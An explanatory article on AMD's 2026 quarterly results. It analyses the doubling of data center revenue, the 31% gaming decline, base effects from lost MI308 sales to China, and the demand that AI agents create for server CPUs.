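# AMD's second quarter of 2026: data center revenue doubles as gaming revenue falls 31%

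## What AMD sells and what it reported in August 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for servers, AI data centers, personal computers and game consoles. On 4 August 2026, AMD (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, a record for the company and 50% more than a year earlier. About nine-tenths of the increase came from the Data Center segment, which sells server processors, AI accelerators and related networking chips. Revenue there rose 107% to $6.7 billion. Revenue in the Gaming business, which sells chips for consoles and for gaming graphics cards, fell 31% to $779 million.

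### The company and its chips

AMD is based in Santa Clara, California. It designs chips but owns no chip factories, so contract manufacturers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make them. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, describes its purchase commitments. The main items include wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips), components, and the substrates on which finished chips sit.

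AMD's revenue in 2025 was $34.6 billion, 34% more than in 2024, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), which corrects part of its annual report. The Data Center segment brought in $16.6 billion of that, a little under half. Its share rose to 58% in the second quarter of 2026.

AMD's oldest product line is the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and programs. AMD sells server CPUs under the brand EPYC and desktop and laptop CPUs under the brand Ryzen, mostly to other companies. In AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Lisa Su named HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro among the firms that build EPYC servers, and Amazon's AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle among the cloud companies that run EPYC in their own data centers and rent out the computing power. She also named Dell, HP, Lenovo and ASUS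 as PC makers that use Ryzen.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), by contrast, performs the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. It was first used to work out the color of every pixel on a screen many times a second, but parallel arithmetic also suits neural networks, whose work consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that work. AMD sells its accelerators under the brand Instinct and still calls them GPUs, although they aren't used to run displays. AMD's *Form 10-K* (2026), the full annual report for 2025, describes Instinct as a product for AI training, AI inference and scientific computing. In training, the accelerators build a model by running through enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers little by little. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write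 a piece of code. A developer trains a model once or a few times, but inference continues for as long as people use it.

All these chips need memory. DRAM, the working memory of a PC, server, console or phone, holds the data in use and loses it when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM chips that sit beside an AI accelerator and supply data much faster than ordinary memory modules could. The same few manufacturers make both, and AI demand has raised memory prices for other buyers.

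AMD sells two kinds of gaming product. The first is the semi-custom chip, a processor that AMD designs for a single customer's product, usually with a CPU and a GPU on the same piece of silicon. TweakTown (2026) lists the PlayStation 5, the Xbox Series X and S, and Valve's Steam Deck and Steam Machine among the devices that contain one. AMD sells these chips to the device makers, so its revenue depends on how many Sony, Microsoft and Valve order. The second is Radeon, AMD's brand of graphics chips for gaming PCs. AMD sells most of these to board makers, which mount the chip on a card with memory, power circuits and a cooler, and sell the card to gamers. The price of a graphics card therefore includes parts that AMD does not make, such as memory.

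What remains is the Embedded segment, which sells chips that go inside other equipment: network switches, aircraft electronics, test instruments, industrial machines.

### The quarter in figures

Companies usually report growth year over year, meaning against the same quarter of the previous year. To calculate it, they subtract the old figure from the new one and divide by the old. This keeps seasonal swings out of the comparison, which matters for AMD because it has generally sold more in the second half of a year than in the first. Comparing with the previous quarter can give a different result. AMD's gaming revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 31% lower than a year earlier but 8% higher than in the first quarter of 2026.

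The quarter covered the thirteen weeks ending 27 June 2026. AMD reported the revenue and growth figures below, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Part of AMD | Revenue ($ million) | Change year over year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 6,718 | +107% | 58% |
| Client | 3,062 | +23% | 27% |
| Gaming | 779 | −31% | 7% |
| Embedded | 977 | +19% | 8% |
| **Total** | **11,536** | **+50%** | **100%** |

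Client is AMD's name for its PC processor business. Client and Gaming have separate rows here, but since the start of 2025 AMD has run them as a single segment called Client and Gaming. That segment's revenue rose 6% to $3.8 billion in the quarter, so the fall in gaming doesn't show in the total. AMD still publishes revenue for each business, but it gives operating profit only for the two combined.

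AMD attributed the Data Center segment's growth to strong demand for EPYC processors and Instinct accelerators. The Client business grew because AMD shipped 34% more PC processors than a year earlier. Their average price fell 6% because laptop chips made up a larger share of the mix. But Su told analysts that AMD was planning for a weaker PC market in the rest of the year as memory and other components became more expensive. The Embedded segment had its fastest growth in more than three years, with demand from networking, aerospace and defense, and communications customers.

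AMD reports profit in two ways. GAAP profit follows generally accepted accounting principles, the rules American companies must use in their official accounts. Non-GAAP profit is the company's own adjusted figure, which leaves out items that management considers outside the core business. AMD's operating profit this quarter was $1,990 million under GAAP and $3,094 million on the non-GAAP basis. Nearly all of the gap comes from $544 million of amortization, which spreads the cost of technology and other assets from past acquisitions over several years, and $503 million of employee pay in shares. AMD also excluded a $483 million gain on its long-term investments from non-GAAP net income, which lowered that figure. The 107% rise in data center revenue and the 31% fall in gaming revenue are unaffected because AMD does not adjust revenue.

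AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million. Its shares fell anyway, and the hardware site HotHardware reported that they were down more than 5% on the morning it covered the results.

### What AMD said about gaming

In its press release, AMD wrote that gaming revenue had fallen "due to lower semi-custom revenue" and gave no other cause. Taken literally, this attributes the entire 31% decline to console chips.

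On the call with analysts the same day, Su said gaming revenue had declined "primarily due to lower semi-custom sales at this stage of the console cycle". (The console cycle is the years between one generation of consoles and the next.) She gave no further explanation for consoles. Graphics revenue had "also declined", and she pointed to higher costs for memory and other components across the industry, which had "contributed to higher graphics card prices and weighed on overall demand". By her account, AMD therefore sold less to the companies that make the cards.

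Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, gave the same main cause a few minutes later and added a comparison with the previous quarter. Since the first quarter of 2026, semi-custom sales had risen and Radeon shipments had fallen. Console chips were the reason gaming revenue had grown from the previous quarter, even though their sales were well below the level of a year before.

In its quarterly report, AMD again attributed the second-quarter fall in gaming revenue "primarily" to semi-custom revenue, without mentioning graphics. For the first six months of 2026, in which gaming revenue fell 15%, it wrote that higher Radeon sales had offset part of the decline in console chips. If Radeon sales rose over the half-year but graphics revenue fell in the second quarter, as Su had told analysts, then Radeon must have sold well in the first quarter, and the weakness she described was fairly new.

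In August, AMD reported one number for gaming, without separate figures for consoles and graphics cards. The word "primarily" was its only indication of how the fall was split between the two.

Much of the press coverage combined Su's two sentences. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year* (2026) put the 31% fall next to her remark that prices had "weighed on" demand, and changed demand for graphics cards to "consumer demand". Anyone who read only the headline would think that AMD's chief executive had blamed high prices for the whole fall. The article itself is better, because it quotes the press release on semi-custom revenue, mentions the late stage of the console cycle, and gives Su's sentence on graphics in full. However, the line introducing her sentence makes it sound as if she were explaining gaming revenue in general.

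TechSpot's *AMD's data center business just more than doubled* (2026) went further, adding in its headline that "gaming is paying the price". This hints at a trade-off between the two businesses that neither Su nor Hu had put forward when they explained the fall. The article places Su's comment on graphics cards straight after the 31% figure and omits AMD's main explanation, lower semi-custom revenue. TechSpot then applied the point about costs to consoles, writing in its own words that higher costs and price-sensitive buyers had hurt sales tied to the Xbox, the PlayStation 5 and the Steam Deck. The Verge's *AMD’s datacenter business is booming while gaming takes a backseat* (2026) opens with much the same claim, that price rises and component shortages had slowed sales of those three devices and so reduced AMD's gaming revenue. The Verge's explanation may turn out to be right about consoles,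 but AMD had not offered it.

HotHardware reported that Su attributed the slump to the console cycle and separately noted the decline in graphics.

In August, Hu told analysts to expect gaming revenue to fall by a strong double-digit percentage from the second quarter to the third. It hardly changed, at $773 million, but that was 40% below the third quarter of 2025, while Data Center revenue rose 97%. AMD's explanation for the gaming decline was worded differently from three months earlier. According to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AMD attributed the decline mainly to lower revenue from semi-custom chips and graphics, naming the two together.

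## How much the two percentages depend on the year before

AMD's 107% rise in data center revenue and 31% fall in gaming revenue are both comparisons with the second quarter of 2025, which was unusual for both businesses. US export controls had just stopped AMD from selling one of its accelerators in China, which held data center revenue down, while gaming revenue had jumped 73% from a year before. Both percentages are correct, but they would have been smaller against a more ordinary quarter.

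### The change in dollars

AMD's revenue rose by $3,851 million, from $7,685 million to $11,536 million. Averaging the growth rates of AMD's four businesses won't give the company's 50%, because the businesses differ so much in size. What does add up is each one's contribution, meaning its change in dollars divided by the whole company's revenue a year earlier. For Data Center that is 3,478 ÷ 7,685, or 45.3 percentage points. The same sum for the other businesses, using the revenue figures that AMD published in August, gives this:

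| Part of AMD | Q2 2025 ($ million) | Q2 2026 ($ million) | Change ($ million) | Contribution to growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 3,240 | 6,718 | +3,478 | +45.3 |
| Client | 2,499 | 3,062 | +563 | +7.3 |
| Embedded | 824 | 977 | +153 | +2.0 |
| Gaming | 1,122 | 779 | −343 | −4.5 |
| **Total** | **7,685** | **11,536** | **+3,851** | **+50.1** |

Data Center revenue rose by about ten dollars for every dollar that Gaming revenue fell. If Gaming revenue had stayed level, AMD's total revenue would have grown by about 55% instead of 50%. Client revenue rose by $220 million more than Gaming revenue fell, which gave the combined Client and Gaming segment its 6% growth.

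Gaming's share of AMD's revenue fell from 14.6% to 6.8%, while its sales fell 31%. The share fell more steeply because AMD's other revenue grew. If Gaming had brought in the same $1,122 million as the year before, its share would still have dropped to 9.4%.

### The missing sales to China

AMD could no longer sell the MI308, a version of its Instinct accelerator for the Chinese market. In its release for the second quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) reported about $800 million of "inventory and related charges" because of the export controls. When a company holds chips it can't sell, it has to lower their value in its books, and the reduction counts as a cost in that quarter. The charges therefore reduced AMD's profit but not its revenue, which the lost sales reduced separately.

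Data Center revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was still 14% higher than a year earlier, because growth in EPYC more than made up for the missing MI308 shipments. But it was 12% lower than in the first quarter of 2025, falling from $3,674 million to $3,240 million.

In that release, AMD put a figure on the charges but not on the lost sales. It isn't hard, though, to see how the 107% responds to different guesses. Suppose AMD would otherwise have sold another *L* million dollars' worth of MI308 chips in the quarter. Then:

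growth = 6,718 ÷ (3,240 + *L*) − 1

With *L* at zero, this gives the reported 107%. Lost sales of only $119 million would bring growth down to 100%, so the statement that data center revenue "more than doubled" depends partly on the controls. With *L* at $434 million, which would have kept the segment level with the previous quarter, growth is 83%. With *L* at $800 million, equal to the charges, it is 66%.

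The $434 million is probably too low. AMD had record server processor sales in that quarter, so the rest of the segment, which is mostly accelerators, must have shrunk by at least that much. The $800 million is harder to interpret. It is roughly what the chips had cost AMD, and customers would have paid more, but AMD would presumably have sold them over several quarters. Growth of about 70% or 80% seems a fair estimate, though the margin of error is large.

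Comparing 2026 with 2024 avoids the guesswork about 2025. Data Center revenue was $2,834 million in the second quarter of 2024, so it grew 137% in two years, or about 54% a year. Growth was only 14% in the first year and much faster in the second, partly because revenue was recovering from the slow year.

The 107% accurately measures the growth in AMD's data center revenue. The adjustment matters when that figure is used to judge how fast demand for AI chips was growing, because Chinese demand for the MI308 presumably still existed in 2025, but AMD wasn't allowed to meet it.

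The lower starting figure also explains part of the apparent acceleration during 2026. AMD (2026) reported data center growth of 57% for the first quarter, and the rate almost doubled to 107% in the second. The first-quarter rate compared revenue with the $3,674 million of a year earlier, before the China sales stopped. Against that same figure, second-quarter revenue was up 83%. About half of the jump from 57% to 107% therefore came from higher sales, and the other half from the lower starting figure.

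### A strong year for gaming

Gaming, by contrast, is compared with a strong quarter. Its revenue rose from $647 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $1,122 million in the second, and AMD credited higher semi-custom revenue and strong demand for Radeon. For all of 2025, AMD (2026) reported gaming revenue of $3.9 billion, up 51%.

Gaming revenue of $779 million in the second quarter of 2026 was 20% higher than in the second quarter of 2024, before that surge. But mid-2024 was a low point, because gaming revenue had fallen 30% in three months, from $922 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $648 million in the second. Compared with that first quarter, the 2026 figure is 16% lower.

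AMD's gaming revenue varies less by half-year than by quarter. In the first six months it was $1,570 million in 2024, $1,769 million in 2025 and $1,499 million in 2026. The 2026 figure was about 5% lower than two years earlier, a much smaller decline than the 31% second-quarter fall, which is measured against a strong 2025.

Data Center revenue in the first half of the year was $5,171 million in 2024, $6,914 million in 2025 and $12,493 million in 2026, which is growth of 81% in one year and 142% in two. The gap between Data Center's growth and gaming's is very wide from any of these starting points, and only its exact size changes.

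### Segment profits

The base effect is stronger in the profit figures because the $800 million of charges directly reduced profit. The Data Center segment went from an operating loss of $155 million in the second quarter of 2025 to an operating profit of $2,103 million a year later, an improvement of $2,258 million. The MI308 is a data center product, so adding the charges back to that segment is reasonable. Without them, the segment would have made about $645 million in 2025, and the improvement would have been about $1,458 million.

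That is still a big gain. The segment's operating profit was 31% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Without the charges, it would have been about 20% a year earlier. It was 25% in the first quarter of 2025 and 26% in the second quarter of 2024.

Percentage changes are of little use when the starting figure is a loss. AMD's August release lists the whole company's operating income as "Up 1585%", from a loss of $134 million to a profit of $1,990 million. The formula divides the change by the size of the loss, so a smaller loss in 2025 would have produced a bigger percentage. With a loss of $1 million and the same profit, the increase would have been 199,100%.

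The non-GAAP figures have the same problem, because AMD left the MI308 charges in its main non-GAAP results for 2025. Non-GAAP operating income rose 245%, from $897 million to $3,094 million. Without the charges in the 2025 figure, the increase would have been about 82%. Non-GAAP gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, rose from 43% to 56%. AMD's 2025 release put the margin without the charges at about 54%, so about 11 of the 13 points came from the absence of those charges in 2026.

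The Client and Gaming segment's operating profit fell 24%, from $767 million to $582 million, even though its revenue rose 6%. Here too the starting figure was high, compared with $496 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $166 million in the second quarter of 2024.

AMD reports the two businesses' profit together, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much gaming contributed to the $185 million drop. Gaming is unlikely to explain all of it. If it did, AMD would have lost 54 cents of profit for each dollar of lost gaming revenue, in a segment that had been earning about 21 cents on the dollar. And the Client business, with $563 million more revenue, should have added some profit. AMD was probably also earning less on each dollar of PC processor sales, which would fit the shift toward cheaper laptop chips.

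### From the start of 2025 to the end of 2026

The table below shows each quarter of 2026 beside the quarter of 2025 that AMD compares it with, in millions of dollars. Figures for the second half of 2025 are rounded, and those for the fourth quarter are AMD's full-year totals minus the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Data Center 2025 | Data Center 2026 | Change | Gaming 2025 | Gaming 2026 | Change |
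|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,674 | 5,775 | +57% | 647 | 720 | +11% |
| Second | 3,240 | 6,718 | +107% | 1,122 | 779 | −31% |
| Third | about 4,300 | 8,546 | +97% | about 1,300 | 773 | −40% |
| Fourth | about 5,400 | not yet reported | – | about 800 | not yet reported | – |

Both percentages moved in a misleading direction between the second and third quarters of 2026. Data center growth slowed from 107% to 97%, even though the increase in dollars over the year before rose from about $3.5 billion to about $4.2 billion. The percentage fell only because data center revenue had recovered by the third quarter of 2025, a recovery that included no MI308 revenue from China (AMD, 2025).

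Gaming revenue was almost the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, but its year-on-year fall deepened from 31% to 40% because the third quarter of 2025 had been stronger than the second. Revenue in that third quarter was $1.3 billion, up 181% from a year before. The latest figure of $773 million is also 31% below the $1,122 million of the second quarter of 2025. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was only about $800 million, so if AMD sells another $773 million of gaming chips next quarter, the reported decline will shrink to less than 10% without any improvement in the business.

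The third-quarter profit comparison is easier to interpret than the second-quarter one because it doesn't start from a loss. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025) put Data Center operating profit at $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was $2.882 billion, up 168%, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026), written for the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. The segment's operating margin rose from 25% to about 34%. Client and Gaming profit fell 34%, from $867 million to $573 million.

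By then, almost all of AMD's growth came from Data Center, which supplied $1,828 million of the $1,841 million that the company's revenue gained between the second and third quarters of 2026. The segment's share of revenue reached 64%, up from 47% a year earlier, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) mistakenly gives Data Center's 97% growth as the growth of AMD's total revenue, which was 45%.

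AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. The midpoint is 66% more than a year earlier and 27% more than in the third quarter. 凤凰网 reported that Su expected growth to speed up as AMD made more Helios racks and Venice processors. AMD did not break the forecast down by segment, but if the other businesses only repeat their third-quarter revenue, Data Center would need to bring in about $12.2 billion, about 125% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025.

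TechSpot reported that Su expects AMD's revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and that Hu expects the data center business to make up more than 80% of the total. Both could happen without the rest of AMD shrinking. If the fourth quarter turns out as forecast, revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion, including roughly $19 billion from PCs, gaming and embedded chips. Growth of 80% would raise the total to about $94 billion, and the same $19 billion would be a fifth of it.

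### AMD's forecasts for gaming

AMD has been more pessimistic about gaming than its results so far justify. In May 2026 it forecast that gaming revenue would fall by more than 20% from the first half of the year to the second. First-half revenue was $1,499 million, so the forecast implied less than $1,200 million in the second half, or an average of under $600 million a quarter.

Hu's August forecast of a strong double-digit fall was in line with that. But gaming revenue fell by $6 million in the third quarter, or less than 1%. A 23% drop would have taken it from $779 million to about $600 million.

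The error was large enough to affect the company's total. AMD's third-quarter revenue of $13,377 million was $377 million above the midpoint of its forecast. AMD didn't publish the gaming figure behind that forecast, but if it had assumed gaming revenue would fall 20%, gaming would account for about $150 million of the difference.

It is unclear why gaming held up. Console makers may have taken some chips early that AMD had expected to deliver in the fourth quarter, in which case the fall has only been postponed. Or AMD may have been too pessimistic about demand.

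AMD's November outlook, as 凤凰网 reported it, covered total revenue, gross margin and operating expenses but gave no figure for gaming. AMD did not sound hopeful on the call. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD plans for a weaker PC market in 2027*, described gaming revenue as contracting, and TechSpot quoted Su saying higher component prices had brought "a bit of a slowdown in the sell-through", meaning sales to final buyers.

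The May forecast would come true only if gaming revenue fell below about $426 million in the fourth quarter, a drop of 45% from the third quarter. In 2025, gaming revenue fell by more than a third between those quarters. AMD had forecast that drop. According to a machine-generated summary of its November 2025 call on the site VectorShift, gaming revenue was "expected to be down strong double digits", which is similar to Hu's wording in August 2026. Even a repeat of that drop would leave gaming revenue at about $500 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, and revenue for the second half of the year only about 15% below the first half.

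## Server processors and the demand created by AI agents

AMD's sales of EPYC server processors rose by more than 70% from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Accelerators do the heavy arithmetic of an AI model, but Su says the AI boom also increases demand for CPUs because AI services need a lot of conventional computing around the model, and AI agents need more of it than chatbots do. An agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, using other software to run code, search files or look things up.

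### Three uses for a server CPU

In its July 2026 presentation, AMD (2026) sorted the demand for CPU servers into three groups.

General-purpose servers run websites, databases and business applications, as they did before the AI boom. AI agents add some traffic when they read web pages or look up orders. On AMD's May earnings call, Su said she expected this part of the market to grow by perhaps a low double-digit percentage a year (AMD, 2026).

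A head node, which AMD also calls a host node, is a server whose CPUs manage a group of accelerators. The CPU receives requests, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), schedules the work, and moves data to and from the accelerators. If it can't keep up, expensive accelerators sit idle. In a test described in the footnotes to its presentation, for example, AMD kept part of a language model in the CPU's memory and sent it to an Nvidia accelerator as needed. The system produced 148 tokens a second with 6 gigabytes of the model stored this way, but only 62 with 20 gigabytes. The connection between the two chips was nearly full, which limited the speed. Venice supports a connection twice as fast, and AMD projects up to 1.8 times the output from it, based on a calculation rather than a measurement.

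Agent servers provide what AMD calls sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can run code and open files without disturbing anything else on the machine. A data center may need thousands of sandboxes at once, so the buyer wants as many cores (separate processing units on a chip) as possible per watt.

### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The work might go like this:

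| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| 1. The service receives the request and checks the account | CPU in a general-purpose server |
| 2. Software turns the text into tokens and puts the job in a queue | CPU in a head node |
| 3. The model reads the request and writes a command to search the code | Accelerator |
| 4. The sandbox runs the search and returns the matching files | CPU in an agent server |
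| 5. The model reads the files and writes a fix | Accelerator |
| 6. The sandbox applies the fix, builds the program and runs its tests | CPU in an agent server |
| 7. If a test fails, the model reads the error and steps 5 and 6 start again | Both in turn |
| 8. The service saves the result and sends the answer | CPU in a general-purpose server |

A simple chatbot skips steps 4 to 7, but an agent may repeat them dozens of times, and each repetition needs both kinds of chip.

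How the time divides between the CPU and the GPU depends heavily on the tools an agent uses. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed five agent workloads on two machines. In one workload, a system that looks up documents before answering a question, the search ran on the CPU and took 81% to 83% of the total time. That share is probably not typical, because the system used an exact search, which compares the question with every stored document. In Toolformer, a model that calls on tools such as a calculator, running the model itself took 88% of the time on one machine and 77% on the other, which had a better GPU. This drop matters for AMD's argument because faster accelerators leave the CPU's steps as a larger share of the total time.

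*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured electricity instead. An agent used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) to complete one task from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. A problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, took 313 kilojoules. But the GPUs' share of the machine's power stayed between 55% and 59% for every type of work, so agents did not shift the balance toward the CPUs. The paper attributes this largely to the machine, which had two powerful CPUs for its two GPUs. The test also ran only one agent at a time, which is less efficient than serving many users together, as data centers do.

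It is reasonable to say that the tools an agent uses run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, but the large model that directs the agent still normally runs on accelerators. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, therefore went further than the evidence allows in writing that agents "can run much more efficiently on CPUs than they can on GPUs".

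### How many CPUs per GPU

On the May call, an analyst asked Su whether sales of CPUs for agents would come at the expense of GPUs. She said the CPU sales were largely additional, according to AMD's transcript. Systems had mostly had one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, she said, with the CPU serving only as a head node. She saw the ratio moving closer to one to one, and said CPUs could even outnumber GPUs if there were enough agents.

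For a data center with 8,000 accelerators, that would mean going from 1,000 or 2,000 CPUs to 8,000. Su said the ratio was hard to predict exactly, and research on the question is at an early stage. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) notes that current language model benchmarks don't adequately capture the relationship between CPU and GPU in agent work.

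Even if customers bought one server CPU for every accelerator, they would still spend more on accelerators. AMD estimates that in 2025 customers spent about $26 billion on server CPUs and about $200 billion on data center accelerators, or 13 cents on CPUs for each dollar spent on accelerators. For 2030, it forecasts $220 billion for CPUs and $1.4 trillion for accelerators, or 16 cents per dollar.

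Su said that CPUs would take up a larger share of each gigawatt of computing that customers install. Where a site's power supply is fixed, power used by the extra CPUs isn't available for accelerators, so those CPUs are fully additional to accelerators only if customers can also find extra power.

### Units, prices and the move from Turin to Venice

EPYC revenue grew by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 70% in the second. On the August call, AMD forecast growth of more than 80% for the second half of the year. Kovar reported that third-quarter growth exceeded that rate, with server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubling.

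Su told analysts that AMD's server processor shipments and average prices both rose by double-digit percentages in the second quarter, with shipments rising more. If revenue rose by exactly 70%, AMD shipped roughly 30% to 55% more server processors than a year earlier, at prices 10% to 30% higher. The top of the shipment range assumes the smallest double-digit price increase, 10%, and the bottom assumes that shipments and prices grew almost equally.

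Part of the price increase reflects bigger chips. In May, Su said that AMD was passing on some of its own higher costs, but Hu added that each new generation has more cores and therefore sells for more. AMD's figures for the largest Turin and Venice models illustrate this:

| | Turin (EPYC 9965) | Venice (EPYC 9996) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 192 | 256 |
| Threads (tasks it can run at once) | 384 | 512 |
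| Memory bandwidth | 614 gigabytes per second | 1.6 terabytes per second |
| Power | 500 watts | 600 watts |
| List price | $11,988 | $14,904 |
| List price per core | $62 | $58 |

The chip's list price rises by 24%, although the price per core falls by about 7%. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so list prices are only a guide to what they pay.

The second-quarter growth came from Turin and the generation before it, Genoa, which AMD was still shipping in large numbers. Venice did not contribute because AMD launched it in July and made its first sales in the third quarter.

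AMD estimates that Venice is 1.8 times as fast as Turin, but the comparison favors Venice by using the lower of two Turin scores. In one footnote, AMD compares an estimated score of 4,900 for a two-processor Venice server with 2,740 for Turin on a standard test of integer arithmetic. Another footnote lists a published Turin score of 3,240 on the same test, which would make Venice about 1.5 times as fast.

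AMD has also designed a rack for agent work. Kovar described Helion, which holds up to 144 Venice processors and no accelerators. (Its name is one letter away from Helios, AMD's accelerator rack.)

### An estimate of the split between EPYC and Instinct

AMD publishes one revenue figure for the Data Center segment and doesn't split it between EPYC and Instinct. On the August call, however, AMD said that EPYC sales had risen by more than 70% and that Instinct sales had more than doubled.

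Treat the segment as two parts: EPYC, and everything else, which is mostly Instinct. Let *w* be EPYC's share of the segment's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Then:

*w* × (growth of EPYC) + (1 − *w*) × (growth of the rest) = 107%

The two stated minimums don't determine *w*, because 107% is above both. But if Instinct sales had tripled, AMD would presumably have said so, which suggests they grew by less than 200%. By the same logic, EPYC sales probably grew by less than 80%. The table assumes 75% growth for EPYC and shows the results for different values of *w*, in millions of dollars.

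| EPYC's share in Q2 2025 (*w*) | EPYC, Q2 2025 | EPYC, Q2 2026 | Rest, Q2 2026 | Growth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,620 | 2,835 | 3,883 | 140% |
| 60% | 1,944 | 3,402 | 3,316 | 156% |
| 70% | 2,268 | 3,969 | 2,749 | 183% |
| 80% | 2,592 | 4,536 | 2,182 | 237% |

The 80% row fails, because the rest would have more than tripled. The highest value that works is about 74%.

The lower end can be estimated from the whole server CPU market. AMD put its share of server CPU revenue at 46% in 2026. It had been gaining share, so it presumably had no more than 46% of the $26 billion market in 2025. That would put EPYC's revenue for 2025 at $12 billion at most, or 72% of the segment's $16.6 billion. At a one-third market share, it would have been $8.7 billion, or 52%. EPYC probably made up more of the segment in the second quarter of 2025 than in the year as a whole, because AMD had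 lost its MI308 sales to China.

The 60% and 70% rows therefore look the most likely. In those rows, EPYC revenue is roughly $3.4 billion to $4.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the rest of the segment is $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion. These estimates would change by several hundred million dollars under a different reading of "more than doubled".

If the estimates are about right, EPYC was still the larger business but supplied a little less than half of the $3.5 billion increase. Slightly more than half came from accelerators, whose growth was measured against a weak quarter a year earlier.

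CPUs became the faster-growing part of AMD's data center business, at least for the third quarter. Server CPU sales more than doubled while the segment as a whole grew by 97%, so the rest of the segment must have grown by less than 97%. Both CPUs and Instinct had record revenue, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026).

### A market forecast that nearly quadrupled

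AMD has changed its forecast for the server CPU market in 2030 twice within nine months:

| Date of forecast | Market in 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $60 billion | about 18% |
| May 2026 | over $120 billion | over 35% |
| July 2026 | about $220 billion | over 50% |

All three are consistent with a market of about $26 billion in 2025. AMD's forecast rose because it assumed a higher growth rate, compounded over five years, not because it found that the existing market was bigger than it had thought.

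In November 2025, AMD was already writing that AI adoption "creates new demand for CPUs", and Su later said that early signs of this demand were the reason for the $60 billion forecast. She said that agents had since spread much faster than AMD expected.

Nearly all of the forecast growth would have to come from AI. If the entire $26 billion market of 2025 had been general-purpose computing and grew by 12% a year, in line with Su's "low double-digits", it would reach about $46 billion in 2030. Head nodes and agent servers would have to supply the remaining $174 billion or so. The forecast depends heavily on agent sandboxes, which Su said on the August call were the smallest part of the market at the time but would be the largest in 2030.

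Su said in May that AMD had asked customers for their longer-term forecasts and analyzed the workloads itself. The customers' plans are useful evidence of future demand, and few outsiders can see them. But buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they will need, and AMD has a reason to believe them.

Actual sales are better evidence, and so far they have exceeded AMD's guidance. In August, AMD expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November it expected revenue to double, Wheatley reported. Intel's data center revenue was also growing strongly, so AMD wasn't simply taking business from its main rival.

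The size of the market is harder to check. If EPYC brought in $3.4 billion to $4.0 billion in the second quarter and that was 46% of the market, then customers were buying server CPUs at a rate of about $30 billion to $35 billion a year. That is well above the 2025 level, but the market would need to reach about $40 billion in 2026 to stay on the path to $220 billion. The strong third quarter makes that plausible. The sales seem to support a year or two of very fast growth, but they provide little evidence about 2030.

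### Supply, Intel and Arm

AMD's server sales in 2026 depended on chip supply as well as customer demand. In May, Su described the supply chain as tight. In August, AMD gave improved supply as one reason for raising its second-half forecast. It had been securing more wafers, substrates and packaging, the step that assembles finished chips. AMD's other products compete for some of that capacity. Su visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October, and Wheatley reported that Su expected supply to increase substantially in the coming year.

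Shortages at Intel may have helped AMD. Intel's shares fell by more than 30% in late October after it gave a weak forecast, and investors also worried about its ability to meet demand. Customers who can't get enough Intel processors can buy from AMD instead, because its chips use the same x86 instruction set and run the same software. Some of AMD's gains could reverse if Intel's supply improves, and one analyst on the May call suggested it was already improving.

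AMD's processors also do better in published tests. A two-processor Turin server scored 3,240, against 2,510 for one with Intel's Xeon 6980P, which has a list price about $2,000 higher than AMD's chip. AMD's goal is more than half of the market. Its current share is 46% by its own figure, which measures revenue rather than the number of chips. On the August call, Su made the narrower claim that AMD had gained share of x86 server revenue, which excludes competitors whose processors aren't x86.

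Those competitors use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Amazon designs Graviton processors for its own cloud, Nvidia makes Vera, and Arm now has its own server chip. Nvidia puts Vera into its AI racks, so AMD has little chance of selling head-node CPUs for them. Su argued in May that Arm-based chips suit particular jobs and that large cloud companies will use them alongside chips like AMD's. She added that even companies with their own CPUs buy many from other suppliers. Kovar reported that OpenAI chose Turin CPUs for the head nodes of its first custom AI accelerator.

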